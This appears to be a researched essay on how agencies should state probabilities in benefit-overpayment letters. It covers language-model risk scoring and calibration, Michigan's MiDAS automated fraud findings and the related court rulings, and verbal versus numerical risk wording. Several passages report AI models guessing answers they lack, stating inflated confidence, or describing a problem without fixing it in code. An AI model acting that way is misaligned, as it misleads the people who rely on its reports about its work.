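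Zhang and Coston tested whether language models spot this problem when asked to build a risk model. Without a hint, none of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic addressed it in their code for child-welfare or healthcare data. Five newer models, tested in September 2026, addressed it in 23% of child-welfare attempts and 2% of healthcare attempts. In 57% of the child-welfare attempts, they acknowledged the problem in their explanation but did not address it in the code. Success rose to 99–100% when the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, so a competent analyst can prevent this failure.

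### From a group to one person

If the agency has done all this properly, it can report that about 1 in 4 flagged claims contain an overpayment. That rate describes a group of 6,500 claims and does not establish whether the claimant reading the letter was overpaid.

The same claimant also belongs to many groups. The rate of overpayment is 2% among all claims, 25% among flagged claims, 10% among flagged irregular workers and 75% among flagged claims with a payroll mismatch. Each rate is correct for its own group. Similarly, Cruz and colleagues say that a language model's score cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once, so their prompts specified that the person was a US resident surveyed in 2018.

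A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group for which the agency has enough checked cases, and to include all the evidence it holds. Quoting 25% after the payroll record has arrived would be misleading, as would quoting 75% to an irregular worker without checking whether that rate holds for irregular workers. But the group can become too narrow. If the agency matched on every detail, the group would contain only one person, and the rate would be the unknown fact the agency wanted to estimate.

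By this standard, no probability ever applies to an individual, and agencies, like doctors, have to act on group figures anyway. A 1 in 4 chance may be a good reason to look at a claim, but it is a mistake to present the group's figure as something the agency has discovered about the claimant.

The figure can also depend on which model the agency chose. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) coined the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where models that perform almost equally well disagree about the same people. Under the formal definition in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), this occurs when another model has an error rate within a small tolerance ε of the best model's but gives at least one person a different answer. Because disagreement about one person is enough to meet that definition, researchers also measure *ambiguity*, the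 share of people whose answer depends on which near-equal model the agency uses, and *discrepancy*, the largest share whose answers would change if the agency switched to one particular alternative.

In the invented case, a second model might also flag 1,600 overpaid claims and 4,900 correctly paid ones, so its flags would be right exactly as often as the first model's. Yet it could, in the extreme, flag none of the correctly paid claimants whom the first model flagged.

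Two models can give the same yes-or-no answers for everyone and still produce different risk estimates for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance varied in their predictions for individual patients, but that models with a greater capacity to learn varied less.

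Who gets flagged matters even when the total number of mistakes is the same. It doesn't affect planning for the review team's workload, but the claimant's letter is supposed to give reasons, and conflicting predictions may lead to contradictory explanations, as the 2019 work points out. An agency can test for conflicting predictions by training several equally good models and running the claim through all of them. If the results range from 9% to 40%, the agency should not print either number as the claimant's risk.

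### Language models as risk scorers

An agency could skip the statistical model, give a language model the file and ask how likely an overpayment is. Cruz and colleagues were among the first to test this idea systematically, using 17 models and five prediction tasks. For the income task, they turned each person's census answers into a short description and asked the model a multiple-choice question. They used the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as the score.

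Most of the models ranked people well. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a high earner above a low earner 85% of the time, and a conventional model trained on 1.5 million census records did so 90% of the time. The probabilities were much worse. GPT-4o mini had a calibration error of 0.24, compared with almost zero for the conventional model. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to give scores near 0 or 1 even when the person's details left the answer uncertain.

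Asking outright for a number reduced GPT-4o mini's error to 0.05 but made its ranking slightly worse. The error for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. At least one language model was well calibrated on each task, but not always the same one, so an agency would need its own outcome data to find out which model is well calibrated for its task.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 316 tasks from 31 datasets, including ones from finance, medicine and social surveys. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model. The scores for a task were often all too high or all too low, which suggests that they reflected the relevant facts but not the base rate. Success on one task also did little to predict success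 on another, even with the same data. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's ranking ability came from differences between datasets. A model that predicts rent arrears well could therefore fail to predict undeclared earnings from the same files.

Work from 2026 gives little reason to drop the conventional approach. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* used GPT-4o to infer Florida voters' race from their names. GPT-4o's raw probabilities had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.03 for a simple classifier trained on a language model's labels. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a language model's predictions of which defendants would reoffend explained nothing that the researchers' existing data didn't already explain.

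Most of this research on individuals used models from 2024. Today's models are far more capable and may well rank people better, but they still cannot deduce from one person's file that 2% of this agency's claims contain an overpayment, because the file does not include that rate.

Newer models can make accurate estimates when given relevant data. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) showed GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the results of other AI agents on cybersecurity tests, then asked them to estimate how often a given agent succeeded. The models' calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. They were estimating success rates over many tasks, not making predictions about people, but the result suggests that an agency should put its own checked figures in the prompt.

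### How far to trust stated confidence

A language model that drafts letters can also give an estimate of its confidence in its own answer, but the accuracy of these estimates varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Two models beat the human tester, and model scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was if anything underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

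Results on records are less encouraging. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) examined five models that answered questions from tables, a task close to a drafting model's work with a case file. Four of them stated an average confidence between 95% and 99%. The paper advises against using these figures to decide when a system should decline to answer in high-stakes work.

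An overconfident model's confidence estimates may still help identify its less reliable answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates of success were much too high, but it gave a problem it solved a higher estimate than one it did not solve about 71% of the time. If testing showed the same pattern in case files, an agency could use low stated confidence to pick drafts for closer human review, but it still could not print the percentages, because they would be too high.

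Many leading models also guess when they lack an answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among all those it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

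These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42% and amounts to wrong answers on about 5% of the whole test. The questions also concern general knowledge, not benefit claims. But a model drafting from a file with little information often lacks the answer too, and these figures suggest that some models are much more likely than others to answer anyway. If the file contains no measured probability, the agency should instruct the model to leave the number out and check that it does.

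## Deciding whether to ask, warn, find or accuse

An agency with a well-measured probability must still decide what to write. If 3 in 4 claims with a certain kind of payroll mismatch contain an overpayment, the agency could respond to one such claim by asking the claimant about the mismatch, cutting the payment or opening a fraud case. These steps need different evidence, and an agency that words its letter carelessly can accuse someone by accident.

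The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. For example, a registrar who pronounces a couple married changes their legal position. Austin also distinguished judging that something is so from deciding that it should be so. "We have stopped your benefit because you were working" does both. The agency can decide to stop the benefit, but its decision can't make it true that the person was working.

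### Five kinds of statement

Suppose the benefit in the invented case falls by 50p for every extra £1 earned, so £200 more in wages reduces the benefit by £100. The agency could write any of these sentences to the claimant.

| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence it needs | What it commits the agency to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "What were your wages for May, before tax?" | A reason to ask, such as a flag | Reading the answer before acting |
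| Notice of a discrepancy | "A payroll record shows wages for May that are £200 higher than you declared." | Both figures, and a check that the record seems to be the claimant's | Letting the claimant see and correct the record |
| Provisional finding | "We think you earned £200 more in May than you declared. We will consider your reply before we decide." | Enough to make the finding more likely than not | Giving its grounds and being ready to change its mind |
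| Final decision | "From 1 July we will pay you £100 a month less." | Facts that meet the legal standard of proof, and the power to act on them | Defending the decision on appeal and undoing it if it is wrong |
| Accusation of intent | "You knew your wages were higher and declared less to get more benefit." | Evidence of what the claimant knew and meant to do | Proving a state of mind |

A flag with a 1 in 4 chance of being right is enough reason to ask a question, provided the wording allows an innocent answer. "Why did you not declare all your wages?" doesn't, because an honest claimant cannot answer it without accepting that some wages were missing. The agency should also explain what it will do if the claimant doesn't reply.

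A notice that two figures differ is true even if the payroll record is wrong, so it is useful at an early stage.

In a provisional finding, the agency says which account it believes. With both the flag and the payroll record, it would be right about three times in four, so it can reasonably write that it thinks the claimant earned more. About a quarter of the people who received this letter would have good grounds to object, and the finding is provisional only if their replies can change the result. If the agency has already cut the payment, it has made a decision, even if it calls the letter a provisional finding.

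An agency can often lawfully make a final decision while some doubt remains about the facts, because many civil courts and tribunals need only find a fact more likely than not. It should express that doubt but state the decision itself without hedging. "Your payment may be reduced" would hide the fact that the agency has already decided to make the cut. A better version would be, "From 1 July we will pay you £100 a month less. We have relied on a payroll record that we think is correct." Admitting doubt will probably encourage appeals, which may worry officials, but some of those appeals will come from people whose payroll record is wrong.

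An accusation of intent needs evidence of what the claimant meant to do, and more certainty about the wages does not provide it. The agency could be 99% sure that the payroll figure is right and still not know whether the claimant hid the money or declared take-home pay by mistake. An altered payslip, or a message asking the employer to keep some shifts off the books, would help to settle that.

### Keeping fact, inference, decision and intent apart

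A language model will repeat any confusion in the case file, so the agency should record these things as separate entries:

- **Observed fact:** a payroll record shows wages for May £200 higher than the claimant declared.
- **Inference:** the record is probably accurate and probably belongs to this claimant.
- **Decision:** pay £100 a month less from 1 July.
- **Intent:** no finding.

The drafting model can state the fact and the decision plainly, present the inference as the agency's view, and leave out intent unless an official has recorded a finding of intent and the evidence for it. The letter might read, "From 1 July we will pay you £100 a month less. A payroll record shows wages for May £200 higher than you declared. We think the record is accurate and is about you. If we are wrong, please tell us."

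Small changes of wording can undo this separation. "You did not declare £200 of your wages" states the inference as fact. "You failed to declare" also implies fault, and "you concealed" alleges intent. If a claimant replies that they worked an extra shift, writing "you admitted" makes a helpful answer sound like a confession. A reviewer can catch most of this by matching every sentence in the draft to one of the four entries.

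### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency combined these steps on a large scale. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could open a fraud case, decide it and start collecting the money without human involvement. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules of the form "if the claimant gives this answer, record that result".

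A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between benefits and wages. Employers reported wages quarterly, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. In her dissent from a later appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), Judge Batchelder gives the example of someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 from a new job in March. That person would appear to have earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks without work.

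MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. It told claimants that somebody had raised "a question of eligibility and/or qualification", without explaining what had caused the suspicion. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and then, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" The second question came with eight possible answers, and these determined the result:

| Answer to the second question | What MiDAS did |
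|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or somebody else had filed the claim or reported for the claimant | Recorded fraud |
| The claimant had reported take-home pay, misunderstood the reporting rules, thought the employer had reported the earnings, or had not yet been paid when reporting | Demanded repayment but treated the error as a mistake |
| "Other" | Left the case for a person to decide |
| No reply in time | Recorded fraud |

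Answering "No" to the question about intent made no difference. Someone could deny lying, truthfully tick "I needed the money" as their reason for claiming, and still receive a finding of intentional fraud. The list of reasons had no option for people who believed they qualified.

Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to respond, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether anyone had done so. A federal investigation later found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from claimants failing to reply.

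People had many innocent reasons not to reply. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so it often contacted people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. It sent questionnaires to online accounts they might no longer use or mailed them to old addresses. Silence is evidence of fraud only to the extent that dishonest people are more likely than honest ones to stay silent. Suppose 95% of dishonest claimants and 90% of honest ones fail to answer. In the invented case, the chance of fraud would then stay at about 1 in 13, the same as with only the flag and the payroll record.

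The Michigan agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that the form have a title making clear it was about fraud, explain that the employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, and state the amount at stake. They also wanted an examiner to review the system's recommended decisions. But they suggested offering fewer innocent answers on the form too, and wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. The agency's new form left out the clarifications and dropped the old form's warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

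The agency first clearly accused claimants in its notice of the finding, which read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". It demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times their value. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, did not answer her questionnaire. The agency asked her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

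Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The agency had collected almost $6,000 from her by July 2016. She later signed a court settlement admitting fraud, so Grant Bauserman's is a clearer case of a false accusation. The agency billed him $19,910 and took his tax refund while his protest was pending. When it examined the information he had sent, it concluded that he had been eligible all along, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

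### How many findings were wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. In the other 22,589, an investigator had taken part after the computer opened the case, and the agency reversed 44%.

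The agency said that in most of the cases where MiDAS's accusation of fraud was reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A letter that asked only for the overpaid money back would therefore have been accurate in many of these cases.

Reversing a fraud finding did not always prove the claimant innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the cases in which staff had taken part. In that group, 72% of the reversals were of findings based on averaged quarterly wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often did not do. Some of these claimants may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had no adequate evidence of it.

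Findings were reversed less often when investigators took part, which suggests that investigators prevented some mistakes. The difference does not show how many, because investigators may have received different kinds of cases, and staff could use the same logic trees as the computer. Even when investigators took part, more than four in ten findings were reversed.

Other error rates are also in circulation, mostly because they describe different sets of cases:

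- **93%** comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the arithmetic: of 22,427 cases reviewed, 20,965 were not fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the figure when more than half of the 53,633 flagged cases were still unchecked. Accounts differ on whether the agency or the state's Auditor General carried out that review, and Batchelder noted in 2023 that others had since questioned the number.
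- **92%** concerns appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes it to a state audit in which only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.
- **47.5%** is the reversal rate in the interim report, which the final 44% replaced.
- **About 70%** is the overall rate in the completed review. MIRS News Service reported 43,928 overturned findings in total.

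The 85% figure is the best one for decisions the computer made alone, because it covers the most cases. It leaves out the people who appealed, and it depends on the agency's judgment of its own work.

### What the courts decided about the notices

Cahoo and others sued agency officials and contractors, arguing that the state had deprived them of property without due process. The several rulings in their case are easy to misreport because the courts were answering different questions.

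In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed the due process claim to continue. As Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarises it, the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that officials ended their eligibility and seized tax refunds without a meaningful process beforehand. The right to a hearing before such a loss was already clearly established. The court had not yet tested the allegations against the evidence.

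In December 2020, the district court let the claims against two contractors go ahead. In deciding whether the plaintiffs could sue, it found they had shown that notice was inadequate.

In a second ruling in 2021, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the questionnaire did not give adequate notice of the alleged misconduct, and that the agency could have fixed this cheaply by adding a basic reason for its suspicion. The court found that the later overpayment notice adequately explained why the agency thought it had paid too much, for example because the claimant had quit a job, but that it arrived too late. It found that the later fraud notice gave only a conclusion, with no allegations that a claimant could dispute.

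The plaintiffs did not win outright, because the court could not tell how the poor notices had affected each of them. Someone had checked Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she could not remember whether she had read the documents. The court left such questions for a trial. It also denied two senior officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages suits unless they violated a clearly established right.

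The Sixth Circuit reversed that refusal in June 2023, by two votes to one. The majority declined to decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process. It held that the two officials could not have known from earlier cases that these documents were inadequate in these circumstances. The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and they lost money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. The majority added that it "does not make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings" that require assessing intent, but this did not change the result.

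The majority also quoted the district court as saying the notices gave "an adequate description" of the wrongdoing, but the district court had used that phrase only for the overpayment notice and had found the fraud notice inadequate. Batchelder would have let a jury hear the case. In her view, the plaintiffs' loss began with the fraud determination, so the questionnaire was the only notice that counted.

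The appeals court therefore neither approved the wording nor ruled it unconstitutional. The trial court's criticism can still help anyone drafting a letter, but the 2023 ruling weakened its legal authority.

Bauserman sought compensation in the state courts. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek money from the state for the due process violations he alleged. It assumed his allegations were true and did not rule on the wording of the forms. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

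A settlement in an earlier federal lawsuit made Michigan's 2015 reforms binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). State law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer.

### Whether a high probability can justify blame

MiDAS is easy to condemn because it was usually wrong about fraud, but it is harder to say whether an agency could accuse someone on very good statistics alone.

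Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), imagines a woman injured because a taxi drove dangerously. She did not see its colour, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company. The chance that Red Cab was responsible is 60%, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay on that basis. Thomson argues that the number of red taxis has no suitable causal connection to the accident. A witness's report of seeing a red taxi would be better evidence, because the taxi's colour would help explain the report.

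Lara Buchak applies a similar idea to blame in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014). Someone's phone disappears from a room that held one man and one woman, and the owner knows only that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner's *credence*, or degree of confidence, that the man took it should be about 91%, but it would still be unfair to blame him. Buchak argues that blame requires believing that the person did it, and that a high credence does not always justify that belief.

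David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is *sensitive* if the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. They think courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. If an agency punishes people for resembling past fraudsters, a claimant gains little by being honest, since honesty does not change the resemblance.

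By this test, the payroll record in the invented case is good evidence about wages, because it would probably have shown the lower figure if the claimant had earned only what they declared. But it would look the same if the claimant had confused take-home pay with pay before tax, so it cannot support an accusation of intent. Neither can silence after a letter to an old address, since a claimant who never received the letter would not reply either.

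The best reply is that all evidence is statistical. People trust witnesses because witnesses are usually right, and a DNA match is persuasive because few people share the same profile. An agency that ignored a pattern that was right 99% of the time and relied on witnesses who were right 80% of the time would accuse more innocent people. Defenders of the sensitivity test can answer that a DNA match usually passes it, since an innocent suspect would probably not have matched. But an agency still loses accuracy if it rejects a very reliable pattern because it fails the test.

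That cost is a good reason to let agencies use statistics to choose which claims to investigate, but a weaker reason to let them accuse people on statistics alone. If fraud flags were right 99% of the time, 10 of every 1,000 people accused would still be innocent. Those 10 could show that a payroll record was wrong or explain why they had misread a form, but they could not answer a letter based only on their claims resembling those of people who had lied.

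## Choosing words or numbers for the probability

An agency that asks about a discrepancy or makes a provisional finding may want to tell the claimant how sure it is, using either a number or a *verbal probability* such as "possibly" or "likely". Words are easy to write and don't claim a precision the agency lacks, but readers have to guess what they mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 such phrases. On average, people took "likely" to mean about 66%, "possible" about 46% and "unlikely" about 20%. These averages are of limited use in a letter about an overpayment, because people tend to read the same word differently when the news is bad.

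### Why "possibly" sounds more certain in bad news

People read a higher chance into the same word when the news is worse, which psychologists call *severity bias*. Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) that this bias comes from politeness. Someone who says it will possibly rain is unsure about the weather, but someone who tells a friend "you've possibly had enough to drink" is usually quite sure and is trying not to offend. Listeners know this, so they may suspect that a speaker giving unpleasant news is more certain than the words suggest.

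The researchers asked 810 adults in France to imagine that their family doctor had said they would "possibly" go deaf and would "possibly" suffer from insomnia. Both conditions had an incidence of about 4% in France, so participants had no obvious reason to think one more likely than the other. For each condition, participants rated how well ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The researchers took the percentage each person rated highest and averaged these percentages. They then asked participants whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of doubt or out of tact.

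| Average peak | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| All 810 participants | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Those who thought the doctor was unsure | 0.57 (669 people) | 0.55 (324 people) |
| Those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 0.71 (141 people) | 0.74 (486 people) |

Only 17% took "possibly" as tact when the news was insomnia, but 60% did when it was deafness. This shift accounts for nearly all of the bias. If only 17% had read "possibly deaf" as tact, and the peaks within each group had stayed the same, the average peak for deafness would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.67. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases showed no bias, with peaks of 0.57 for insomnia and 0.56 for deafness.

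The experiment tested only one word, in an imagined conversation. The researchers left out 131 people who thought insomnia was worse than deafness, which made the pattern clearer. A more serious weakness is that participants explained the doctor's motive after giving their percentages. Some may have chosen a high number for another reason and only then decided that the doctor was being tactful.

### From illness to accusations

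The claim that recipients of adverse judgments read probability words in the same way is an inference. The closest direct test is an earlier experiment by the same researchers. In *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) gave 112 business students in Leeds neutral predictions, such as a snowstorm in Scotland, and unwelcome statements, including "You have probably made a big mistake". The average peak for "possibly" was 0.58 in the neutral statements and 0.70 in the unwelcome ones, and for "probably" it was 0.67 and 0.80.

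One of the unwelcome statements, "You have made a big mistake", is fairly close to "you have declared the wrong wages". But another was a demand for a lift to the airport, and all of them addressed the reader as "you", while the neutral statements did not. The speakers were named individuals, not government agencies. Other experiments studied how people describe a criminal suspect's guilt to the police. None of these experiments measured how an accused person reads "possibly" in an official letter.

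The patient relies on the doctor to learn how likely deafness is, but the claimant in the invented benefits case may already know what they earned and reads the letter to find out what the agency believes. A claimant who takes "possibly" as tact may therefore conclude that the agency has made up its mind and that replying is pointless.

Readers have some reason to suspect that a probability given in words understates the risk. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a hypothetical friend that a car had a 50% chance of breaking down, or that some shares had a 50% chance of losing their value. Participants chose one of seven phrases and explained their choice. In about 42% of cases, they said they had wanted to be tactful or to avoid blame if they were wrong. Those speakers chose a phrase that understated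 the risk about 41% of the time, compared with 10% for speakers who only wanted to inform. An agency can have the same motive to avoid blame, for example if its lawyers add "may" to every sentence.

Switching to numbers doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people can also take a number as a polite understatement. Sirota and Juanchich (2012) found this in four experiments, reported in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* They varied whether the speaker was blunt or tactful, so their results are better evidence of cause than people's answers when asked afterwards about a doctor's motives. The effect appeared with percentages and with phrases such as "1 chance in 3". A claimant might read "a 50% chance" as a gentle way of saying "we are sure". A number at least leaves less room for this than "possibly" does, and the agency can explain where the number came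 from.

### What language models mean by the same words

If a language model chooses the word, it may attach a different probability to that word than the reader does. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

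A model that means 50% might therefore write "possible", which a reader might take to mean 37%. Severity bias raises the reader's estimate, but an agency should not count on the two errors cancelling out. The human average also varies, from 37% in this comparison to 46% in the table by Duan and colleagues and 59% for the French participants who imagined insomnia. The studies used different methods, but a word with such a wide range is a poor choice for reporting a measured probability.

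Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model to turn that word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was 4.5 points from the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by answering 50 every time. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the test and may do better. But an agency that sends thousands of letters might well choose a small, cheap model, and the small models had the largest errors.

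A model can also know the usual meaning of a phrase and still use it badly. Duan and colleagues studied this with a method called VOCAL, which works out what a model's phrases are worth from how often its answers are right. The steps are:

1. The model answers questions with known answers and includes phrases such as "I think" or "very likely".
2. The method gives each phrase a number between 0 and 1. An answer's confidence, *c*, is the average of the numbers for the phrases in it.
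3. It adjusts the numbers to make the following penalty as small as possible across all the answers, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

penalty = −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

Confident wrong answers receive a large penalty. If a model used only the phrase "I think" and was right 60% of the time, the penalty would be smallest when "I think" had a value of 0.6. Another term pulls similar phrases towards similar values, so that rare phrases don't receive implausible values. The method judges similarity by overlapping sequences of three characters or words. These are probably characters, in which case "likely" and "unlikely" would count as similar, which is a drawback when assigning them probabilities.

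When GPT-4o answered science questions, the fitted value of "very likely" was 36%, while people take the phrase to mean about 85%. For "almost certain", the fitted value was 68%, compared with 92% for people. The fitted value of "likely" was zero, which probably reflects a small number of examples more than settled usage. These figures describe an older model on one set of questions, so they are not a reliable guide to the wording of another model's letters. They show why asking a model what "very likely" means is a poor way to find out how often it will be right when it uses the phrase.

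An agency that translates its letters cannot assume that "we think" will express the same doubt in every language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the opening words of AI answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often, so they may read less doubt into a hedge.

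The safest approach is to take this choice away from the drafting model. An ordinary program can insert a fixed probability sentence based on the agency's own checked figures, and the agency can instruct the model not to reword it. The program can then check that the sentence is unchanged in the finished letter.

### Comparing the formats

If the agency has only the flag, the chance of an overpayment is about 1 in 4. The agency could express this in several ways.

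| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "We may have paid you too much." | Short and familiar | Readers choose their own number or take "may" as tact |
| Percentage | "There is a 25% chance that we have paid you too much." | Precise | It sounds like a measurement of this claimant |
| Frequency | "We paid too much in about 1 in 4 cases like this." | Makes clear that the figure describes a group | Readers may picture the overpaid claimants and forget the rest |
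| Word with number | "It is unlikely (about a 25% chance) that we have paid you too much." | The number limits what the word can mean | The word may influence readers more than the number |
| Phrase pointing towards the allegation | "There is a chance that we have paid you too much." | Warns the claimant | Draws attention to the overpayment |
| Phrase pointing away from it | "It is doubtful that we have paid you too much." | Leaves room for an innocent explanation | A claimant may ignore the letter |

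Stating the probability as a frequency can make a person seem more dangerous, although a frequency fits the agency's figure, which is a count of past cases. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether patients in mental hospitals would harm someone after discharge. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) gives the figures for one comparison. When clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

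The percentage and the frequency are mathematically the same. In follow-up studies, the percentage brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while the frequency created frightening images of violent patients. A caseworker who reads that "25 of every 100 claimants like this were overpaid" might similarly picture the 25 who were overpaid.

The effect does not seem to occur with every reader. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that frequencies led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. These clinicians were also all judging someone else. A claimant who is reading about their own case and knows they declared their wages correctly may find it easier to picture the innocent group.

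Studies of the public also suggest that format matters. *Frequency or total number*, which compared ways of presenting Covid-19 figures, found that people saw the least risk when they read a proportion. Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension*, examined the tendency to see a risk as greater when it is written as "1 in X". In these health experiments, that tendency and severity bias independently raised people's estimates. "1 in 4" may therefore seem like a greater risk than 25%, even to readers who don't think the news is especially bad.

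A sensible response is to keep the frequency and mention both groups: "We paid too much in about 1 in 4 cases like this, and the right amount in about 3 in 4." None of these experiments tested that wording in a benefits letter. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of a 2019 study of jurors, gives some support for combining formats in court. It advises experts to present violence risk in more than one format so that jurors don't overestimate it.

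The direction of a phrase, positive or negative, can matter more than its numerical meaning. *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?* (Juanchich and Villejoubert, 2009) describes an earlier experiment by Teigen and Brun in which people read about a treatment with roughly a 30% chance of success. The treatment was recommended by 90% of people when a positive phrase expressed that chance, but by only 32% when a negative phrase expressed about the same chance.

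Juanchich and Villejoubert then asked French students to play a criminal profiler and put a computer's estimate of the chance that a suspect was guilty into words for a police officer. When the estimate was 20%, nobody chose a phrase that pointed towards guilt. The researchers suggest that participants may have been reluctant to risk accusing an innocent man. By that standard, "there is a chance that we have paid you too much" is more accusing than the phrase most people would choose for 25%.

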